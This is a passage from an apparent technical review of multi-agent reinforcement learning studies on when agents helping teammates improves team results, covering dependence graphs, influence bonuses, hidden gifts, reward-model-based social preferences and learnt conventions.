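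Exchanging recommendations reduced clashes even among agents given selfish instructions, from 21.0 per run to 12.8. Under cooperative instructions, it reduced them from 21.4 to 8.6. These agents were free to ignore any recommendation, whereas suggestion sharing trains an agent to follow its neighbours' suggestions, which leaves it more exposed to a dishonest neighbour.

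## Conditions under which helping raises team results

Mutual help and suggestion sharing both assume that an agent can do something useful for a teammate and can learn what that is through training. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 examine conditions under which helping works. None tests MH-MARL, so the conclusions drawn from them about mutual help are inferences.

### When an agent's action can reach a teammate

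A robot at one end of a warehouse cannot immediately help a robot at the other end. Le and Ta represent this with a dependence graph, which has an arrow from robot 1 to robot 2 whenever robot 1's current state or action can influence robot 2's next state. The arrows therefore change as the robots move.

The meeting time $T_{ji}$ is the number of steps before an action by agent $j$ can reach agent $i$ along these arrows. Suppose robot 2 stands between robots 1 and 3. Robot 1 can get in robot 2's way at the next step, so their meeting time is 1. Robot 1 can affect robot 3 only through robot 2, which takes 2 steps. If no chain of arrows ever connects two robots, their meeting time is infinite.

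When Le and Ta train agent $j$ to raise agent $i$'s return, they count agent $i$'s rewards only from the meeting time onwards. The policy of agent $j$ changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla\log\pi_j(a_j|s_j)\sum_{k\ge T_{ji}}\gamma^k r_{i,k}\Big]$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s reward $k$ steps after the action. Leaving out the earlier rewards, which the action cannot have affected, removes some of the noise that comes with a team reward.

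Le and Ta also calculated how much data this saves. Let $\Gamma$ be the sum of $\gamma^{T_{ji}}$ over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, using the largest average that any policy could produce. In their guarantees, the number of samples needed with the graph, divided by the number needed without it, is

$$\frac{\Gamma}{N^2}$$

for a team of $N$ agents. With ten agents and a discount factor of 0.99, this ratio is 0.10 if the agents never affect one another, 0.64 if every effect takes 50 steps to arrive, and 0.99 if every agent affects every other at the next step (calculated here). The graph therefore saves a lot only in teams whose members rarely interact. The guarantees are upper limits, so actual savings may differ. They also cover only convergence to a point where small policy changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

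### Foraging with local and team rewards

In the foraging game that Le and Ta used, agents and food items have levels. A group of agents can collect an item if their levels add up to at least the item's level, and in the ordinary version they split the reward according to their levels. Local rewards consistently worked better than a team reward. The difference was largest on a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and four items, where rewards were so rare that every method with a team reward struggled.

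Le and Ta then changed the rules so that each item needed at least two agents and only the one with the highest level received the reward. Every algorithm that used local rewards failed in two of the three tasks with these rules, both of which had two agents. The weaker agent gets no reward for helping, so it has no incentive to help, and the stronger one can't collect anything alone. Local rewards worked better with a third agent, probably because a mid-level agent can get the reward when it works with a weaker one.

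The dependence graph did well under both sets of rules. Le and Ta added it to two common algorithms that limit how far a policy can change in one update, as suggestion sharing does. MAPPO has a centralised critic, and IPPO trains each agent's critic on that agent's own observations. The table gives the average reward over six tasks, three of each kind, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

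| Algorithm | Local rewards | Team reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Mutual help might also do well in the two-agent tasks where local rewards failed. The weaker agent earns nothing whatever it does, so with an accurate critic its gate would always be open, and the stronger agent could use its own critic to request that the weaker one come to the food. However, the stronger agent could learn to make this request only after the two had collected some food by chance. The help loss would also need adapting to the game's discrete actions, such as "up" and "left".

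For foraging, Le and Ta's algorithm learnt the graph by training one network to predict agent $j$'s action from agent $j$'s state, and a second to predict it from both that state and what happened to agent $i$. If robot 2 suddenly brakes, for instance, robot 1 has probably just entered the doorway. If the extra information reduced the uncertainty about the action by more than 10%, the algorithm added an arrow from $j$ to $i$. The learnt graph worked almost as well as a hand-made one that connected agents within two cells of each other.

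In a simplified version of StarCraft, the learnt graph did not improve results overall. Le and Ta point out that their method detects the effects of actions but may miss the effects of states, such as a robot blocking an aisle just by standing there. It also assumes that an agent's own observation is enough to work out who can affect it, which is often untrue when a teammate can approach from out of sight.

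In MH-MARL, every teammate has an expected action for the agent at every stored time step, even if the agent cannot affect that teammate. A dependence graph could remove the expected actions in those cases, but an arrow in the graph shows only that an agent can affect a teammate, not whether the effect would be good or bad.

### Rewarding influence when the team does well

*MAGIC* (Multi-step Advantage-Gated Interventional Causal MARL; Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a bonus for influencing their teammates. Because an agent can also have a large effect on a teammate by crashing into it, the method uses a gate to make the bonus larger when the team is doing well.

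MAGIC measures an agent's influence by comparing the predicted effects of its real action with those of alternatives. Suppose a predator has just stepped aside for its partner during a hunt. A learnt model of the environment predicts the next three steps, then repeats the prediction 64 times, each time replacing the predator's action with a different one and keeping the partner's action the same. From the next step on, all agents follow their current policies, so the replacement can have delayed effects. The influence score $c_i$ measures how far the teammates' predicted states, such as their positions and speeds, differ on average between the real action and the replacements.

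The gate $\kappa$ depends on the team's advantage, estimated as in SEAC but from the team reward. Yu and colleagues subtract the average advantage and divide by the standard deviation to get $\bar A$. Agent $i$ then receives the bonus

$$\lambda\,\kappa\,c_i,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar A}}$$

on top of the team reward, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. At an average moment the gate is half open. Two standard deviations above average, it lets through 88% of the bonus, and two below, 12%.

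This gate never closes completely, and the bonus is never negative. In an invented example, a disruptive action with an influence score of 3 at a bad moment would earn 0.36 before multiplying by $\lambda$, while a helpful action with a score of 0.3 at a good moment would earn only 0.26. The team reward has to outweigh the bonus to discourage the disruption. All agents share the same gate, so if robot 3 makes a delivery just as robot 1 blocks robot 2, the delivery also opens the gate for robot 1's bonus. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is not meant to identify which agent deserves the credit.

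In three simulated movement tasks, MAGIC improved on SCIC, an earlier method of this kind, by 17.5% to 36.4%. SCIC rewards only influence on the next step and has no gate. Across six StarCraft maps, MAGIC won 86.0% of games, compared with 78.1% for SCIC and 73.3% for MAPPO, the algorithm to which Yu and colleagues added the bonus. They trained each method five times.

Ablations separate the contributions of the gate and the longer prediction:

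| Version | Return in a hunting task | Games won on three StarCraft maps |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| Without the gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| With the gate, predicting one step | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| MAPPO, no bonus | – | 75.6% |

On the StarCraft maps, an ungated bonus raised the win rate by 8.8 percentage points, and the gate added another 4.4. Influence was therefore useful overall, even without a check that it was good for the team. These figures may overstate the gate's contribution, because the gate is about half open on average and removing it roughly doubles the bonus unless the designer also reduces $\lambda$. The ablation of the gate in mutual help had a similar problem.

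Predicting further ahead helped only while the model remained accurate. The win rate on the three maps was highest when the model predicted three steps ahead, and fell to 74.7% at eight steps and 68.2% at ten, below MAPPO without any bonus. At ten steps, the predictions distinguished influential actions from unimportant ones no better than chance. An agent rewarded for influence it doesn't have can therefore do worse than one with no such reward.

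The MAGIC gate opens when the team benefits, whereas the gate in mutual help opens when the helper loses little. But MAGIC's agents already share a team reward, so these results don't show whether its gate could lead an agent with only a local reward to give up some of that reward for the team.

### Help that the recipient cannot see

Three steps is too short to detect help whose benefit comes much later. Malenfant and Richards designed a task where the benefit is delayed and the help is invisible in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move around a grid, and each sees only a 3-by-3 block of cells. Each agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each earns another 1.0 if both doors are open. There is only one key, so the agent that uses it first has to drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether a teammate left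 it there, which is why the paper calls the dropped key a hidden gift.

An agent loses nothing by dropping a key it has used, and it can gain a reward of 1.0. The agents therefore have no conflict of interest. The difficulty is learning that the drop led to the reward, because the reward comes only after the other agent finds the key, carries it to its door and opens the door, all within an episode of at most 150 steps.

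Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, and the agents trained with each one opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. MAPPO's agents learnt to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with QMIX and three other methods that combine the agents' value estimates did worse. They ended up either holding on to the key or avoiding it, and seldom opened even one door.

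The researchers then gave four of the algorithms more information:

| Information added to each agent's view | Plain policy-gradient agents | MAPPO, QMIX and COMA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its door is open and whether it holds the key | Below random | Below random |
| Its own last action | Well above random | Still failed |

COMA assigns credit by comparing an agent's action with the alternatives it had. Each plain agent learns from its own experience, using an ordinary actor and critic.

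The agents that succeeded still couldn't see each other's gifts, but each now received its own past actions as input. All the agents had networks with a memory, but without this input, that memory held no direct record of dropping the key. In this task, the giver's ability to remember the gift apparently mattered more than the recipient's ability to see it.

It is unclear why the other algorithms still failed. Malenfant and Richards suspect that MAPPO's limits on policy changes are partly responsible, because IPPO and another method with the same limits also failed the basic task.

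### What the correction term changed

Even the successful agents were unreliable, with success rates that varied a lot during training and between runs. Malenfant and Richards traced this to the shared reward: how much an agent gains by dropping the key depends on whether its partner has learnt to use it, and the partner's policy keeps changing. They added a correction to the usual policy update:

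$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_j}\log\pi_j(a_j|o_j)\,Q(o_j,a_j)+\Psi_j\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\nabla_{\theta_i}J_c\Big],\qquad \Psi_j=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_j(a_j|o_j)]}$$

The first part is the ordinary update for agent $j$. In the second part, $J_c$ is the expected shared reward, and the two gradients together measure how a change in agent $j$'s policy alters the effect of agent $i$'s policy on that reward. The factor $\Psi_j$ uses the last action of the episode and grows in size as that action becomes more predictable.

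A simpler version, called self-correction, replaces the partner's policy with the agent's own, so the agents don't have to share their policies. Over 26,000 episodes, both corrected versions and the uncorrected agents reached fairly high success rates. Results varied least with self-correction and somewhat more with the more general correction, while the uncorrected agents' results had steep spikes. An older method called LOLA, in which an agent takes its partner's next learning step into account, reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable than self-correction.

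The record of past actions therefore made the task solvable, while the correction only made learning steadier. The evidence for the correction comes mainly from these experiments, because its derivation assumes that the episode succeeded and treats two quantities as statistically independent even though both depend on the agents' policies. Self-correction also requires knowing which part of the reward is shared.

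Success also depended on turn order. The agents normally moved in the same order at every step. When Malenfant and Richards randomly chose which agent would move first in each episode, the agents almost never opened both doors.

A critic in mutual help would have an advantage in this task because it receives both agents' actions, including the key drop. But after agent 1 walks away, the key may be outside both agents' views. A critic without memory would then give the same value whether the key was in an open corridor or stuck in a far corner, so it could learn only the average value of dropping the key. This kind of help probably requires both the critics and the policies to have memory.

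### Judging a teammate's outcome by one's own rewards

In the key task, the shared reward gives an agent a reason to help. When rewards are only local, training must account for the recipient's gain in another way. Mutual help uses the recipient's critic for this. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tried to do without the critic's information. Their agents observe what teammates see and do during training but have no access to teammates' rewards or critics.

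Each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ of its own reward and applies it to what happens to a teammate $j$:

$$\hat r_{ij}=f_i(o_j,a_j,o_j')$$

If agent $i$ has learnt that it gains 1 point from eating an apple, it estimates that agent $j$ also gained 1 point when agent $j$ ate one. The estimate is exact if both agents have the same reward function and agent $i$ has enough experience of similar events.

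Mohamed and colleagues used these estimates to give agents different attitudes to their teammates. A benevolent agent gains when its teammates do well on average, while an inequity-averse agent loses when its rewards are higher or lower than theirs. For benevolent agents, the estimates worked best when added directly to the policy update. Each agent uses its own critic to judge whether a teammate did better than expected, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions it took when that happened. For inequity-averse agents, changing the reward itself worked better, as did comparing the agents' expected future rewards as well as their past ones.

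The experiments used three games in which agents do best for themselves by not cooperating. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The other two games resemble Cleanup and Harvest from the tests of suggestion sharing, but in Harvest, agents can also fire a beam that costs them 1 point and its target 50. The table compares the team's total return when agents use their own reward models with the return when they know the true rewards:

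| Agents | Escape Room | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolent, own reward model | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, own reward model | 17.0 | 1,353 | 271 |

In Escape Room, where the best possible total is 17, agents that estimated others' rewards from their own did about as well as agents given the true rewards. In Cleanup, benevolent agents did somewhat worse with estimates than with the true rewards, but a version that added the estimates to the reward matched the benevolent agents given the true rewards, with a return of 1,512.

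Inequity-averse agents did better in Cleanup with their own reward models than with the true rewards, probably because only the agents with reward models also took expected future earnings into account. If only past earnings count, a cleaner looks much poorer than a teammate that has just eaten an apple, and that teammate may stop eating to reduce the gap. Without future earnings, the return of the agents with reward models was only about half as high.

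In Harvest, benevolent agents clearly did better with the true rewards than with their own reward models. Mohamed and colleagues attribute part of the difference to poor reward models, which the large beam penalty dominated. However, a single agent earned about 560 of the team's 657 points. In Cleanup, too, the lowest-earning benevolent agent with true rewards earned nothing, compared with 83 points for the lowest earner that used its own reward model.

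Benevolent agents cooperated less well in larger teams. In Escape Room, they reached 93% of the best possible return with five agents, 69% with ten and 0% with twelve. The policy update averages over all teammates, so the effect of helping any one of them shrinks as the team grows. Mutual-help training also divides its help loss by the number of teammates, and nobody has tested the method in a large team.

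### When teammates value things differently

Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents that judge others by their own rewards make serious mistakes when those rewards differ. In Cleanup, they made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of the five agents, so the other agents' estimates of those two agents' rewards were wrong. Cooperation did not break down. The team's total return was similar to that of agents with the true rewards, and the poorest agent's return was higher, at 101 instead of 1 with benevolent agents and 224 instead of 117 with inequity-averse ones.

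This evidence is weaker than it seems. Agents that knew the true rewards did not act on the difference in how much each agent valued apples either, and those that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, the test therefore can't show whether a wrong estimate would mislead agents that would otherwise have acted on the difference. The difference was also mild, since apples were still good for every agent.

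A harder test would use agents that earn rewards from different events. A crane that earns points for lifting would not account for the benefit to a lorry of reaching the loading bay, because the crane's own reward model gives that arrival no value. Mohamed and colleagues say that their method can't handle such cases. Mutual help can in principle, because it uses the lorry's own critic to determine what to request from the crane. However, this requires access to the critic, which another company might not provide if it owned the lorry.

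A limited view reduced team results more than the difference in values did. When agents in Cleanup saw only a 15-by-15 area, the benevolent agents still produced about 1,280 points, but the inequity-averse ones produced none. The inequity-averse agents' reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, but their estimates of future earnings were wrong. They based those estimates on a teammate's view, which might show part of the map from a position they had never seen it from. Agents given the true rewards also fell to zero return when they estimated future earnings in the same way. An accurate estimate of what a teammate has just earned is therefore not enough if the agent misjudges what will happen next.

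Mohamed and colleagues trained each selected version eight times, with random seeds they hadn't used for tuning. But the method needed careful tuning. In Escape Room with five agents, only 3 of 16 versions reached at least 90% of the best possible return.

### Partners that do not adapt

All these agents trained with the partners they later worked with. An agent trained this way can learn what its partners usually do without learning to respond to them. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) showed how strong this effect can be in a four-agent guessing game.

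At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. All four receive the same reward for accurate predictions. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. The researchers trained agents with and without memory, as well as "blind" versions of both that received no observations.

| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score after replacing two partners |
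|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the team had settled on a convention, a simple pattern of actions that every agent could predict without looking. Measurements confirmed that the sighted agents made little use of their observations. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two members of each team with agents that followed fixed rules, scores fell by about half or more, and sight no longer gave a clear advantage.

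The agents could have learnt more than a convention in the first experiment, but nothing in the task required them to observe their partners. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from the start with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, beginning each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learnt to recognise the cycles and predict the next action. Those without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed.

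The guessing game makes conventions unusually easy to form, since any predictable pattern earns a high reward. A flock has to avoid obstacles in new places every time, so its members can't ignore what they observe. But they can still develop conventions about each other's behavior. If robot 2 always passes on the right, robot 1 may learn to move left at every meeting. This helps with robot 2, but not with a robot from another team that passes on the left.

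Mutual help could strengthen such habits, because each agent learns to do what its particular teammates expect. Training with varied partners, including some that do not adapt, might prevent this. It would also expose agents to teammates that never help in return, which the gate doesn't take into account.

Conventions also make it harder to measure help by moving an agent trained with MH-MADDPG into a flock of MADDPG agents. Its new teammates might do worse because its conventions differ from theirs, even if it is more helpful than the agent it replaced. A fair comparison would put a MADDPG agent from another training run in the same place, since that agent would be just as unfamiliar to the flock.
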